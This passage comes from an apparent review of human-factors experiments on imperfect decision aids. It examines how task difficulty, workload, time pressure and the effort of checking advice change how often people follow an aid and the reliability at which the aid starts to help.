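To learn whether a real aid becomes more useful as the judgement gets harder, researchers would have to repeat the experiment with a program that judges the same images as the participants and whose accuracy can fall on the hard ones.

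## Whether people depend more on an aid when the problem is hard

The example based on Tikhomirov and colleagues' mixture assumed that people defer to the aid on a fifth of trials, however hard the judgement is. If they defer more often on hard problems, a good aid helps them more and a bad one harms them more.

How often people defer to an aid can also change the break-even point if consulting the aid takes attention. Suppose someone is right in 60% of hard cases alone and loses two percentage points of accuracy by attending to the aid. Under the accounting rule, they break even at 64% reliability if they defer in half of cases, but at 70% if they defer in a fifth. So if people defer less often on hard problems, the break-even point may fall less than the baseline argument implies.

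### Two opposing effects

In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg describe two ways difficulty affects how much people depend on an aid. People who find a problem hard have more reason to want help, and may accept the aid's answer even when they could do better alone. But the aid is also likely to make more mistakes on hard problems, and people who notice them may trust and follow it less. Following it less is sensible only if the aid has become less accurate than the user, who is probably making more mistakes too.

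Pharmer and colleagues expected the first effect to be stronger. To test this, they had 56 psychology students steer a simulated ship past another ship on a collision course. An aid called Caskade recommended turning left, turning right or staying on course, but the students made the choice themselves. After each of the 40 scenarios, they saw a score based on how far apart the ships passed, how far they had strayed from their course, and whether they had followed the usual rule of turning right to pass behind the other ship.

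A problem was hard if turning left and turning right would leave the ships almost equally far apart. The researchers made Caskade wrong more often on these problems because rough seas or imprecise sensors would cause a real system to make the most errors when the two options are nearly equal. The table covers the 32 scenarios in which Caskade recommended a turn. Compliance is how often students followed its recommendation.

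| Difficulty | Scenarios | Caskade's error rate | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9 | 0% | 80.6% |
| Moderate | 11 | 27% | 73.4% |
| Hard | 12 | 41% | 64.3% |

Compliance fell as the problems got harder, although the researchers had predicted the opposite. They infer that students learned from the feedback that Caskade was less reliable on hard problems and so trusted it less on them. They also suggest that students may have been overconfident in their own judgement on these problems. However, students rated their trust only once, at the end of the session, so the experiment can't show that they trusted Caskade less on hard problems than on easy ones.

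Half the students also saw a confidence figure for each of Caskade's recommendations. This made no significant difference to compliance, possibly because the figures varied much less than Caskade's reliability. They were 75% to 80% on easy problems, where Caskade was never wrong, and 65% to 69% on hard ones, where it was right only 59% of the time.

### What the correct recommendations add

Difficulty and reliability changed together in this experiment, so the fall in compliance could be a response to either. Compliance may also have fallen simply because the hard problems came with more wrong recommendations, and students rejected some that they could see were wrong.

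Overall, students followed about 75% of the correct recommendations and 57% of the wrong ones. If those two rates had been the same at every level of difficulty, compliance would still have fallen from 75% on easy problems to about 68% on hard ones, which is roughly half the fall in the table.

Looking only at correct recommendations removes this problem. Compliance with these did not differ significantly between easy and moderate problems (p = 0.52), although Caskade was wrong on 27% of the moderate problems and none of the easy ones. Compliance fell significantly from moderate to hard problems (p = 0.01), but it isn't clear whether this comparison also leaves out the wrong recommendations. If it doesn't, the larger share of wrong advice on hard problems would explain about three points of the nine-point drop.

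The results for wrong recommendations also give a reason to doubt the trust explanation. Students who followed a wrong recommendation passed 56 to 58 pixels from the other ship on average, while students who rejected one passed only about 21 pixels away. The feedback on these trials may therefore have given students little evidence that the advice was bad.

### Agreement is not deferral

A student who ignored Caskade but turned the right way on 81% of easy problems would have a compliance rate of 81%. We can't tell how often students deferred without knowing how well they would have done alone, and this experiment had no unaided condition.

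The accounting rule's assumptions give a rough idea of what is possible. A student who defers in a share $p$ of cases agrees with the aid in all of those, and in the rest agrees whenever their own answer happens to match. If the student is right in a share $h$ of cases alone and the aid in a share $r$, with unrelated errors, then

$$\text{Agreement} = p + (1 - p)\left[rh + (1 - r)(1 - h)\right]$$

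On hard problems, Caskade was right only slightly more than half the time, so students' own accuracy hardly affects how often they would agree with it by chance. If their unaided accuracy was anywhere between 50% and 70%, a compliance rate of 64.3% implies that they deferred to Caskade in 24% to 29% of cases. On easy problems, the estimate of how often they deferred depends heavily on their unaided accuracy.

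| Unaided accuracy on easy problems | Implied deferral on easy problems | Implied deferral on hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 52% | 24–29% |
| 70% | 35% | 24–29% |
| 80% | 3% | 24–29% |

If students would have solved more than about 74% of the easy problems correctly without the aid, they deferred to it more often on the hard problems, even though their compliance was lower. Pharmer and colleagues mention that Caskade may be only slightly more accurate than unaided people. If so, the students may well have been above 74% on easy problems, and the researchers' original prediction could be right. This calculation is rough, but it shows that the lower compliance on hard problems is only weak evidence that students depended less on the aid.

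Asking students for their own choice before showing them the recommendation would have settled the matter.

### Mistakes on easy problems

An aid's performance on easy problems can also affect how much people depend on it for hard ones. Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) had people look for targets with an aid and varied which trials it got wrong. In their first experiment, the aid missed targets either on easy trials or on difficult ones. In the second, it made mistakes either on difficult trials only or on both kinds, and the mistakes were misses for some participants and false alarms for others.

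In both experiments, people who had seen the aid fail on easy trials trusted it less and disagreed with it more on difficult trials than people whose aid had failed only on difficult ones. They also needed less evidence to report a target and performed worse overall. The aid's misses and false alarms had similar effects.

The first experiment is especially informative because it separates difficulty from reliability in a way that the Caskade experiment doesn't. The aid that failed on easy trials made its misses only there, yet people depended on it less on difficult trials, where it was the better aid. This suggests that people judge an aid as they might judge a colleague, assuming that one who gets easy things wrong will do even worse on hard things, though a program's mistakes need not follow that pattern.

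Caskade never made a mistake on an easy problem, so its users didn't have that reason to distrust it. They might have followed its advice on hard problems even less often if it had been equally reliable overall but had made a few obvious mistakes. Madhavan and colleagues suggest telling users specifically what an aid is bad at, so they can compare its accuracy with their own.

### Problems that people only believe are hard

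Researchers can also separate the two effects by changing how hard people think a problem is without changing the problem. In 2010, Schwark and colleagues told participants that a trial would be difficult, whether or not it was. This made participants agree with an automated aid more often, according to Patton (2023) in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*.

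This is better evidence for the first effect than a comparison of easy and hard problems would be. If the label doesn't change the problem, people's own answers should match the aid's as often as before, so any extra agreement probably comes from deferral. But the label could also have made people try less hard, and the researchers didn't ask participants whether they believed the label.

Patton similarly tried to change how hard a problem seemed by varying the problems people saw before it. Participants had to work out which of 15 ships on a screen was hostile, after earlier trials with either 2 ships or 28. Patton expected 15 ships to seem harder after 2 than after 28, and people to use an aid more as a result. But the two groups rated the 15-ship problem about equally difficult and didn't differ significantly in how often they used the aid. This result doesn't contradict Schwark and colleagues'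 finding, because the earlier trials didn't change how hard the problem seemed.

### Choosing to switch the aid on

Patton's dissertation, from Colorado State University, distinguishes aids that are always present from aids that people can switch on and off. When the aid was always present, most earlier studies found that people depended on it more as the task got harder, although a few found the opposite. When people could switch the aid on and off, most of the few earlier studies found that difficulty did not affect whether they chose to use it.

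Patton's three experiments gave mixed results. In the first, students dispatched trucks while matching package codes, and could switch on an alert to help with the dispatching. Making the codes harder to match didn't significantly change how many students switched the alert on (55% against 60%). But this change increased their workload without making the dispatching harder.

The other two experiments varied the difficulty of the aided task. In one, 50 people looked for a hostile ship among 5, 10, 15 or 20 ships. The aid highlighted suspicious ships, and it was right 89% of the time with 5 ships but 62% of the time with 20. People switched it on in 52% of trials with 5 ships and 63% with 20. The difference between 5 and 20 ships was significant (p = 0.03), but a test across all four levels was not (p = 0.13), so this is weak evidence that people use an aid more when the task is harder.

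The result was clearer in the last experiment, where people used the aid in 45% of trials with 2 ships, 78% with 15 and 83% with 28. Only the increase from 2 to 15 ships was large and significant. So when people can easily notice a difference in difficulty, it seems to affect whether they use the aid.

In the 20-ship condition, people used the aid slightly more although it was much less reliable, whereas Caskade's users complied less on hard problems. These results are compatible because switching an aid on is a different decision from following it. Someone may want to see the aid's answer to a hard problem and then reject it. In the accounting rule, switching the aid on mainly determines whether the person spends the attention $c$ that it requires, while following its advice determines $p$. If difficulty makes people switch the aid on more often but not follow it more often, they spend more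 attention on it without benefiting more.

In the second experiment, people's accuracy without the aid had almost no correlation with how often they switched it on (r = 0.007). The people who did worst alone didn't use the aid more often than others, even though they had the lowest break-even points and the most to gain.

### Confidence, trust and dependence

Patton found that people used the aid less when they were more confident in their own ability. Between 2 and 15 ships, average self-confidence fell from 3.31 to 2.43, while average trust in the aid hardly changed (3.20 and 3.21). The drop in self-confidence therefore seems to explain the increase in use over the same range better than a change in trust does.

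*Navigating Task Delegation in Human-Automation Teams* (2025) offers a related explanation, that difficulty should affect the use of automation because people tend to think they are better than average at easy tasks and worse than average at hard ones. However, people who think they are worse than others at a task may still think they are better than the aid. Patton also cites research showing that people overestimate their own performance, especially on difficult tasks, which would make them less likely to ask for help when they need it.

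Trust predicts dependence less well than the second effect requires. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed studies that measured both and found that people who trusted automation more did not necessarily depend on it more. An earlier version of the review, in Patton's dissertation, gives an average correlation of 0.15, with individual results between −0.23 and 0.71. At that average, trust accounts for only about 2% of the variation in dependence. The correlation was much higher among Caskade's users, at 0.59 for those who saw its confidence and 0.67 for those who didn't, but trust still accounted for less than half of the variation in their compliance.

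Patton and Wickens also looked at experiments that varied an aid's reliability. As reliability rose, trust increased about twice as fast as dependence. If trust also falls about twice as fast as dependence when reliability drops, users could lose much of their trust in an aid that makes more mistakes on hard problems but still follow most of its advice.

*Supporting detection of hostile intentions* cites evidence that trust increases as a task gets harder, so difficulty may not reduce trust. A designer therefore can't use a trust questionnaire to predict whether people will follow an aid more or less on hard problems, and so can't use it to get the $p$ needed to estimate break-even.

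### The same unaided accuracy, different losses

Bad advice can reduce accuracy more on one task than on another that people find about equally hard, which suggests that difficulty does not largely determine how much people depend on an aid. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* compares an art task and a dermatology task in which people gave a first answer, saw an AI's advice and then gave a final answer. On the five trials in each task where the advice was wrong, people's first answers were right about 51% of the time in both tasks. After the advice, accuracy fell by 17 percentage points in the art task and by 7 in the dermatology task.

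These losses follow closely from the rates at which people gave up right answers, about 33% and 15%. A third of 51 is 17, and 15% of 51 is just under 8. So at the same level of difficulty, the same wrong advice can do about twice as much harm when people accept it more readily.

The comparison can't show why dependence differed, because the participants differed as well as the tasks. The 244 people in the art task were not experts, while the 223 in the dermatology task had an average of 15.5 years of experience in the field. Professionals may be more willing to stand by their own answers, or the advice may have been less convincing for skin conditions than for art.

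Wrong advice can lower accuracy less on a harder task, because people have fewer right answers to give up. If wrong advice made people give up a third of their right answers, accuracy would fall by 17 points from an unaided level of 51%, but by 30 points from an unaided level of 90%. To lose 30 points from 51%, people would have to give up nearly 60% of their right answers.

A trip-planning study of 258 people, which the same paper reanalyses, varied complexity within one task. When the AI's advice was wrong, average final accuracy ranged from 21% to 72% across the six conditions, but most of this difference was already present in people's first answers. Complexity appeared to have a strong effect on final accuracy before adjustment for first answers, but the effect was no longer significant afterwards (p = 0.12). Lower accuracy on a harder task can therefore easily be mistaken for greater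 dependence on bad advice. The study had little chance of detecting a change in dependence, because wrong advice lowered accuracy by less than two points on average.

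## Whether a second task makes a weak aid worth having

According to the resource argument, break-even reliability should fall as a person's other work gets heavier, because the person can give that work the attention an aid frees.

Testing this prediction requires measuring unaided performance at two or more levels of workload. Most dual-task experiments either have no unaided baseline, without which the break-even point can't be found, or use only one level of workload. The results of one of the few experiments that meet both requirements contradict the prediction.

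### Busy pilots with a 60% alert

In Wickens and colleagues' drone simulation, student pilots flew to a series of targets and reported on them, searched the ground for small camouflaged objects on the way, and watched gauges for system failures. An alert helped only with the gauges. Some failures happened while pilots were flying along (low load) and others while they were inspecting something on the ground with the camera (high load).

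One group had no alert and another had a perfect one. The other two groups had alerts with a nominal reliability of 60%. One alert's errors were mostly false alarms, and the other's were mostly missed failures.

| Measure | No alert | Perfect alert | 60%, mostly false alarms | 60%, mostly misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures detected, low load | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Response time, low load | 7.2 s | 2.2 s | 3.0 s | 3.4 s |
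| Failures detected, high load | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Response time, high load | 11.5 s | 4.8 s | 23.3 s | 14.8 s |
| Ground objects found, low load | 89% | 82% | 75% | 61% |

At low load, even the weak alerts more than halved the response time to failures, and accuracy stayed perfect, so break-even reliability on the gauge task alone was below 60%. At high load, pilots with either weak alert detected far fewer failures than unaided pilots, while those with the perfect alert detected slightly more, so break-even was between 60% and 100%. Linear interpolation between the average of the two weak alerts and the perfect one puts break-even at about 94% reliability for detection and 81% for speed. These estimates are very rough, but the heavier load seems to have raised the break-even point on the gauge task.

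The result rests on little data. Each pilot had only ten failures, spread across both workload levels, and the reported statistics imply that this analysis included about 30 pilots, seven or eight per group. A failure also counted as missed if the pilot had not responded within 30 seconds, so pilots who responded too slowly lowered their accuracy scores.

The 60% figure is also unusual, because it means four errors for every ten failures and doesn't count the times the alert was correctly silent. The alert whose errors were mostly false alarms sounded for nine of the ten failures, and three quarters of its alerts were true. A pilot who acted on every alert would have caught 90% of the failures overall, yet busy pilots caught only 42%. They ignored many true alerts or responded too late, so their poor performance can't be the result of following the alert too readily, which is what Wickens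 and Dixon's image of the concrete life preserver would suggest.

The ground search results make even the benefit at low load doubtful. Pilots whose alert mostly missed failures responded to failures about four seconds sooner than unaided pilots, but they found only 61% of the objects on the ground, while unaided pilots found 89%. The differences in ground search were only marginally significant (p = 0.10), and pilots with the perfect alert also found fewer objects than unaided pilots. Some of the shortfall may therefore be chance, but the results show no sign of a gain on the second task.

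Wickens and colleagues analysed the ground search only at low load, so we don't know whether the weak alerts helped busy pilots search. Any gain would have to be large to make up for missing half the failures. Performance on the main mission hardly changed with the alert's reliability, because pilots gave the mission priority.

### The same reliability with a harder judgement

Dixon and colleagues tested only one load, but they measured the second task better, because their students tracked a moving target continuously. Unaided students had a d′ of 3.03 on the gauge task, equivalent to about 93.5% correct with a neutral cutoff. With 60% reliable alerts, d′ was 2.04 when the alert gave false alarms and 2.61 when it missed failures, but only the first was significantly below the unaided level. With a perfect alert, it was still only 3.20. Drawing a line as before puts break-even at about 92%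 reliability, close to the students' unaided accuracy, as the baseline argument predicts. However, the gap between the unaided and perfect-alert groups was not significant, so the estimate is only suggestive.

Counting the second task makes the 60% alerts look even worse, because students who had them tracked worse than students with no alert. Average tracking error was 243 with the alert that gave false alarms and 182 with the one that missed failures. The unaided group's average was either 131 or 98. It's unclear which, because the text appears to swap that group's mean with the perfect-alert group's. On either figure, $g$ in the accounting rule was negative.

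A 60% reliable aid did help in a later drone experiment, reported in *Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (Wickens, Dixon and Johnson, 2006). People used it to look for military targets, a much harder judgement than reading gauges, while they also did another task. The gauge experiment had the same nominal reliability and also gave people other work, so the most obvious difference is the difficulty of the aided judgement. Unaided people caught at least 92% of the failures on the drone's gauges, which left a 60% aid little to improve. A very hard search leaves plenty of room for improvement.

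This comparison suggests that a second task doesn't make a weak aid worthwhile if people do the aided task well without the aid. The second task may still have contributed to the benefit in the hard search, but testing that would require having people do the same search alone. The two experiments also differed in other ways. Dixon and colleagues mention that people in the target search had a perfect alert for the gauges, which relieved them of some other work.

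Wickens, Dixon and Johnson also varied which task people prioritized. When people prioritized a search task whose aid was prone to false alarms, the combined performance of person and aid got worse. An aid's value can therefore depend on the user's priorities as well as their workload.

### What a missing baseline hides

Wickens and Colcombe isolated the effect of load better by making only the tracking harder and keeping the alert's reliability at 75%. In their first experiment, tracking error rose from 193 to 354 when the cursor was unstable. Pilots also responded to conflicts more slowly, but they told conflicts from non-conflicts about as well as before.

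There are two possible explanations for this. Without the alert, pilots might have missed many more conflicts when the cursor was unstable, in which case the alert protected them and its benefit grew with load. Or they might have kept up their detection by letting their tracking get worse, with or without an alert, in which case its benefit to detection stayed the same. Every pilot had an alert, so we can't tell from the experiment which is right.

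The alert's cutoff mattered more than the workload. In the second experiment, the simple on-off alert was again right in 60 of 80 cases, but it gave four false alarms for every miss instead of one. Pilots' average d′ was 3.38, compared with 1.89 in the first experiment, and their tracking was better too. The two experiments used different pilots, and Wickens and Colcombe say they can't fully explain such a large improvement. Still, performance on both tasks differed greatly between two alerts with the same 75% reliability, so an experiment on workload has to keep the ratio of false alarms to misses constant.

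The result is also the opposite of that in Dixon and colleagues' study, where students did worse with false alarms than with misses. One possible reason is that the alerts had different false alarm rates. The on-off alert in the cockpit sounded in 40% to 47% of the cases without a conflict, while the gauge alert sounded in 80% of the trials without a failure.

A 2011 experiment by McBride, Rogers and Fisk had younger and older adults use a 70% reliable aid at three levels of workload. Schuler and Yang report in *Adapting to Imperfect Automation* that workload changed how well the younger adults performed and how often they complied with the aid, but changed neither for the older adults. Textor (2020), in *The Effects of Increasing Degree of Unreliable Automation on Older Adults’ Performance*, cites the same experiment as evidence that workload reduced performance in both groups. The two accounts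 agree that workload affected the younger adults' performance but disagree about the older adults. A change in the younger adults' compliance would alter $p$, and therefore how much each point of reliability is worth. But because the experiment tested only one level of reliability, it can't show where the benefit crosses zero.

### When the aid is wrong

In a 2005 air traffic study by Metzger and Parasuraman, controllers did worse when their aid failed than when they worked without one. *Automated decision aids* (Loft, 2023) describes another task in which people looked for conflicts between aircraft. Compared with working unaided, they were more accurate when the aid was right and made more errors when it was wrong.

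Whether an aid is worth having depends on both what people gain when it is right, $G$, and what they lose when it is wrong, $L$. As in the signal detection account, break-even reliability is $L/(G+L)$. If correct advice adds 10 points and wrong advice subtracts 20, the aid breaks even at 67%. Break-even stays at 67% if a second task doubles both the gain and the loss, but rises to 80% if it doubles only the loss.

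Some evidence suggests that a higher workload makes automation failures worse. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, for each unit that people's workload rose above their own usual level, they were 1.75 times less likely to resolve a conflict that the automation had missed. People with a higher workload than others were no worse. But someone with more to do would probably also miss more conflicts without automation, and the break-even point depends on the difference between their performance when the automation fails and their performance without it.

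Textor reports a result that seems to go the other way. People matched taxis to the nearest customers while watching a message panel for a particular call sign. The aid, which was right 80% of the time, either listed all the distances, suggested the three best pairs or gave a single answer. In the lumberjack effect, automation that does more for people helps more when it works and hurts more when it fails. Textor found this effect with three taxis and three customers, described as low workload, but not with six of each.

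| Aid, with three taxis and customers | Accuracy when the aid was right | Accuracy when it was wrong | Average at 80% reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists the distances | 69% | 73% | 70% |
| Gives a single answer | 88% | 64% | 83% |

The single answer did more harm than the list when it was wrong, but it was much better on average. If these accuracies stayed the same at other reliabilities, the single answer would beat the list whenever the aid was right more than about 32% of the time. Textor had no unaided condition, so we can't tell whether either aid was better than none.

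The study also provides little evidence about the effect of workload from other tasks. Adding taxis and customers makes the matching itself harder, and everyone had the message panel in all conditions. People didn't rate the six-pair version as significantly more demanding than the three-pair version, and they did about as well on the message panel in both.

### Baselines at two traffic densities and two time limits

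*Benefits of Imperfect Conflict Resolution Advisory Aids for Future Air Traffic Control* describes an experiment that included work without an aid, the baseline needed to judge whether a weak aid is worth having. The aid detected conflicts between aircraft and advised how to resolve them. Twelve people controlled simulated traffic at medium density and another twelve at high density. Everyone worked without the aid, with a reliable version, and with two unreliable versions. Even when imperfect, the aid improved performance and reduced workload at both densities.

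This is good evidence that an imperfect aid can remain useful in heavy traffic, but it doesn't show that the break-even point stayed the same. An aid can be above break-even at both traffic densities whether the two break-even points are close together or far apart. For example, an aid that is 80% reliable would help both groups if people broke even at 75% in medium traffic and 55% in heavy traffic, or the reverse.

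More traffic gives controllers more aircraft to watch, and it may also make each conflict harder to resolve because there are fewer safe places to send an aircraft. The experiment therefore combines workload with difficulty, much as happens in a real control room.

Time pressure is another form of load. Like a second task, it leaves less time for the judgement, but there is no other work to benefit from the aid, so $g$ is zero. In *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, Rieger and Manzey (2020) had people search X-ray images of luggage for either 4.5 or 9 seconds. Some had no aid, some had a highly reliable aid and some had one of low reliability, so each time limit had an unaided baseline.

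The effect of time pressure depended on when the advice came. In the first experiment, people saw the advice before inspecting the image, and the shorter time limit reduced performance with or without an aid, which gives no reason to think the break-even point moved. In the second, people saw the advice after inspecting the image themselves, and the shorter limit reduced performance only for those without an aid.

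When unaided performance falls and aided performance doesn't, the aid's benefit grows. Suppose, for illustration, that people with a weak aid are right 75% of the time under both limits, while unaided people fall from 80% to 70%. The aid's effect on accuracy would change from a five-point loss to a five-point gain. The second experiment therefore supports the view that load lowers break-even, at least for advice that comes after people have looked for themselves. A plausible reason for the difference is that such advice takes no time away from looking at the image, which keeps $c$ small.

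Time pressure never improved overall performance, and people with an aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, people accepted or rejected advice about which unmanned vehicle to send on a mission, and they judged the advice less accurately with 12 seconds to decide than with 25. Hurried people may have more to gain from an aid because they do worse without one, but if they are also worse at telling good advice from bad, they will lose some of that benefit.

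### Scoring one task or both

An aid can be harmful by one score and useful by another, as Schuler's numbers show. In a simulated drone mission with 100 ten-second trials, 125 students kept a drifting circle over a cross-hair and reported whether any of four photographs showed a person, who counted as a threat. They could earn up to 10 points per trial for tracking and up to 5 for detection. On each trial, an aid indicated whether there was a threat. The students were in five groups, whose aids were right between 62% and 70% of the time.

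The photographs always showed the truth, so anyone who looked could answer correctly. But students could see only one display at a time, so looking at the photographs took them away from tracking. Schuler found that they earned 3.97 fewer tracking points on trials when they looked.

The table compares three ways to play for the group whose aid was right 68% of the time and who had a threat on 40% of trials. In the table, each correct detection answer earns 5 points and slow reports carry no penalty.

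| Way to play | Correct | Detection points per trial | Tracking points lost | Net points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always look at the photographs | 100% | 5.0 | 3.97 | 1.03 |
| Never look, always answer "no threat" | 60% | 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Never look, always follow the aid | 68% | 3.4 | 0 | 3.4 |

If only detection counts, people without an aid do best by looking at every set of photographs. An aid that people follow blindly would have to be right 100% of the time to match this, so the 68% aid falls far short. If both tasks count, looking is the worst of the three choices, and the aid only has to beat always answering "no threat", which is right 60% of the time. The second task therefore lowers the break-even reliability from 100% to 60%, which makes the 68% aid slightly useful instead of harmful.

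The change comes partly from the unaided baseline. People without an aid can choose how much attention to give each task, and someone who wants the highest total score would stop looking at the photographs. A fair baseline therefore has to come from people with the same incentives as those who have the aid. If the aided people were trying to maximise their total score while the unaided people were trying to detect every threat, the comparison would make the aid look bad even if it helped its users achieve their goal.

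Schuler had no unaided group, so this calculation does not give a measured break-even point. Students also didn't know how common threats were, so they would have had to learn that "no threat" was the better guess. The 3.97 points may also overstate how much looking lowered the tracking score, because students chose when to look and may have looked more often early on, before they were good at tracking. But following the aid would still be better than always looking if looking lowered the score by more than 1.6 points.

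The students in this group did move towards following the aid. The next table compares their first 25 trials with their last 25.

| | First 25 trials | Last 25 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Checked the photographs after an alarm | 65% | 40% |
| Checked the photographs when there was no alarm | 53% | 31% |
| Detection score | 91 | 85 |
| Tracking score | 137 | 185 |
| Total score | 228 | 270 |

The students' total score rose by 42 points even though they lost six points on detection. Someone who scored only detection would conclude that they had become worse at using the aid. Practice explains part of the rise, because every group got better at tracking. The students also checked on about six fewer trials in 25. At 3.97 points each, those trials are worth about 23 points, which is roughly half the gain in tracking and almost four times the loss on detection.

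In Schuler and Yang's earlier experiment, people using the 80% aid got better at tracking without a clear loss in detection. Over four blocks of 25 trials, the average tracking score of 41 participants rose from 156 to 202, while their detection score stayed at about 100. They checked less and spent more of their time on tracking. This experiment also had no unaided group, so it shows how people learned to divide their attention, but not how much the aid contributed to the improvement.

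Counting both tasks doesn't always favour the aid. It made the 60% alerts look worse in Dixon and colleagues' experiment, where students with those alerts also tracked badly. Schuler's students could safely ignore the photographs for a whole trial if they accepted losing some detection points, but students with the gauge seem to have kept monitoring it even when their alert was silent.

### An experiment that would settle it

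The table shows how the main experiments fall short of what is needed to measure a shift in break-even.

| Aided task | Imperfect aids | Loads | Unaided baseline at each load? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone gauges | 60%, with two kinds of error | Two | Yes |
| Hard-to-read gauge | 60%, with two kinds of error | One | Yes |
| Cockpit traffic display | 75% | Two | No |
| Threats in photographs | Five, from 62% to 70% | One | No |
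| Air traffic conflicts | Two unreliable versions | Two traffic densities | Yes |
| Luggage X-rays | One weak, one strong | Two time limits | Yes |

A recent experiment with OpenMATB, a simulation based on a NASA set of cockpit-like tasks, used a wider range of reliabilities. Its 45 participants were split into groups whose automation was 50%, 70% or 99% reliable. Each person handled tracking, monitoring, communications and resource management at five levels of automation, from fully manual to fully automated. Performance improved with both reliability and the level of automation, with no significant interaction between the two.

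The manual level provides an unaided baseline for each reliability group, but the experiment didn't vary load separately, since raising the level of automation both gave people more help and reduced their work. Only the tracking automation could fail, and an indicator showed when it had, so people never had to judge whether it was right, which is the main difficulty with a decision aid. With about 15 people per group, the lack of a significant interaction is weak evidence that 50% reliable automation helps as much as 99% reliable automation.

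A decisive experiment would test aids of several reliabilities, each under several loads, and include unaided trials at every load. It could use the same five aids as the test proposed for difficulty, from 50% to 90% reliable, and tell participants how reliable each one is. The aided judgement would stay the same, while the second task would be absent, light or heavy. The judgement should be hard enough that unaided people are right about 75% to 80% of the time with no second task. If they were right as often as the unaided people watching gauges, almost any imperfect aid would do harm.

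Testing every person at three loads, with each of five aids and unaided, would take too long: the 18 conditions, at 100 ten-second trials each, would take five hours, not counting breaks. Instead, each person could work at all three loads unaided and with two of the five aids, which would take two and a half hours over two sessions. Different people would get different pairs of aids, but everyone would still provide their own baseline at each load, which matters most for finding a shift.

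Experimenters would need to score both tasks throughout, including around each alert, when an aid is most likely to interrupt other work. They would also have to set the value of each task in advance, as Schuler did with points, and give aided and unaided people the same incentives. They could then estimate the break-even point at each workload twice, once from the aided judgement alone and once from the total score.

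The two estimates could lead to different conclusions. Suppose people defer to the aid in half of cases. With no second task, they are right 80% of the time alone and lose two points by attending to the aid, so the aid must be right 84% of the time for them to break even. With a heavy second task, they are right 75% of the time alone and lose five points, so break-even on the aided judgement is 85%, and load seems to make almost no difference. If the aid also improves performance on the second task by the equivalent of eight points, break-even for the total score is 69%, which is 15 points lower than with no second task.

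The size of that drop depends on how much the second task is worth. If the same improvement were worth only four points, break-even under heavy load would be 77%. Researchers should therefore publish scores for each task separately, so that an airline or a hospital can work out break-even with its own weights.

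## Whether the aid saves attention or demands it

A weak aid can be worth having under heavy load if it frees attention for other work, but using it also takes attention. A doctor who gets a computer warning about a prescription has to read it and judge whether to trust it. The doctor may then check it against a drug reference and, if the two disagree, work out which is right. The aid frees attention only if these steps take less effort than the work it replaces.

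Checking an aid's answer can take as much effort as doing the task alone. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, give the example of an AI that estimates the calories in a photographed meal and lists the ingredients as its explanation. Checking the calories of each ingredient is about as hard as estimating the total. Fok (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argues that explanations help only as far as they let people verify the AI's answer, and that most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever the explanation.

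Under the accounting rule, slow checking raises $c$. Suppose a busy person is right 75% of the time alone and defers to the aid in half of cases. If attending to the aid lowers their overall accuracy by two percentage points, the aid must be 79% reliable to make up the loss. If checking its advice raises the loss to eight points, the aid must be 91% reliable.

### When checking saves time

Suppose a task takes $T$ seconds alone. With an aid, the person spends $a$ seconds reading and judging the advice, then $v$ seconds on a check that always shows whether it is right. If it is wrong, they spend $w$ seconds resolving the disagreement and then do the task themselves. The average time with an aid of reliability $r$ is

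$$a + v + (1 - r)(w + T)$$

This equals $T$ when

$$r^* = \frac{a + v + w}{T + w}$$

which is a break-even reliability for time instead of accuracy. The table uses invented times, with one second for reading and judging and two for resolving a disagreement.

| Time to do the task alone | Time to check the advice | Break-even for time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 3 s | 50% |
| 20 s | 3 s | 27% |
| 10 s | 9 s | 100% |
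| 20 s | 19 s | 100% |

A harder task makes a weak aid more useful if checking the aid's output stays quick, but not if checking gets harder too. If checking takes the full ten seconds on the shorter task, even a perfect aid wastes time.

People can still save time with such an aid by not checking it, but then they accept its mistakes along with its correct answers.

In five studies, Vasconcelos and colleagues tested whether people weigh the effort of checking an aid. The 731 participants used a simulated AI to help them find the exits of mazes. Explanations didn't affect how often people accepted the AI's wrong answers (overreliance) on easy mazes, but reduced it on harder ones. Overreliance also fell when explanations were easier to understand and when correct answers earned more money. People seem to check more when checking takes little effort compared with doing the task, or when they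 lose more by making a mistake. Easier checking should lower the break-even reliability, because people lose less when the aid is wrong.

### An aid with almost nothing to read

In *Effects of System Reliability on Workload and Performance in Image Recognition Tasks* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2023), 36 students decided whether pictures showed passenger vehicles, with no other task. They judged 30 pictures without an aid and then 30 with each of three aids. The aids had supposedly picked out the passenger vehicles in advance, so they gave the same answer for every picture. Students rated their workload on the NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire about mental demand, effort and similar aspects of a task.

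| | No aid | 50% aid | 70% aid | 90% aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95.9% | 95.7% | 95.4% | 96.6% |
| Completion time | 32.8 s | 33.0 s | 31.3 s | 27.1 s |
| Workload rating | 33.9 | 35.3 | 31.2 | 25.2 |

Only the 90% reliable aid differed significantly from no aid, reducing both time and rated workload. Straight lines fitted to the results reach zero benefit at 54% reliability for time and 57% for workload, well below Wickens and Dixon's 70%.

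These low figures may be largely due to the study's design. The unaided pictures always came first, so practice could have made every aid look better. If practice alone saved 2.3 seconds, the true break-even reliability for time would be 70%. The aid's reliability also determined how often the same key was correct. With the 90% aid, about nine pictures in ten showed a passenger vehicle, and students might have sped up just as much on those pictures without an aid.

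Students probably looked at nearly every picture, although Xu, Ma and colleagues suggest that they saved time by trusting the more reliable aid without examining every one. Deferring blindly to the 70% aid on just a tenth of pictures would have lowered accuracy by about 2.6 points, but accuracy fell by only half a point. Checking a picture was easy because it took about a second, so the experiment provides little evidence about aids whose advice is slow to check.

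### Overreliance without a second task

If people skip checks because checking is hard, they may rely too much on an aid even when they have nothing else to do. This challenges the view in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that complacency arises when other tasks compete for attention.

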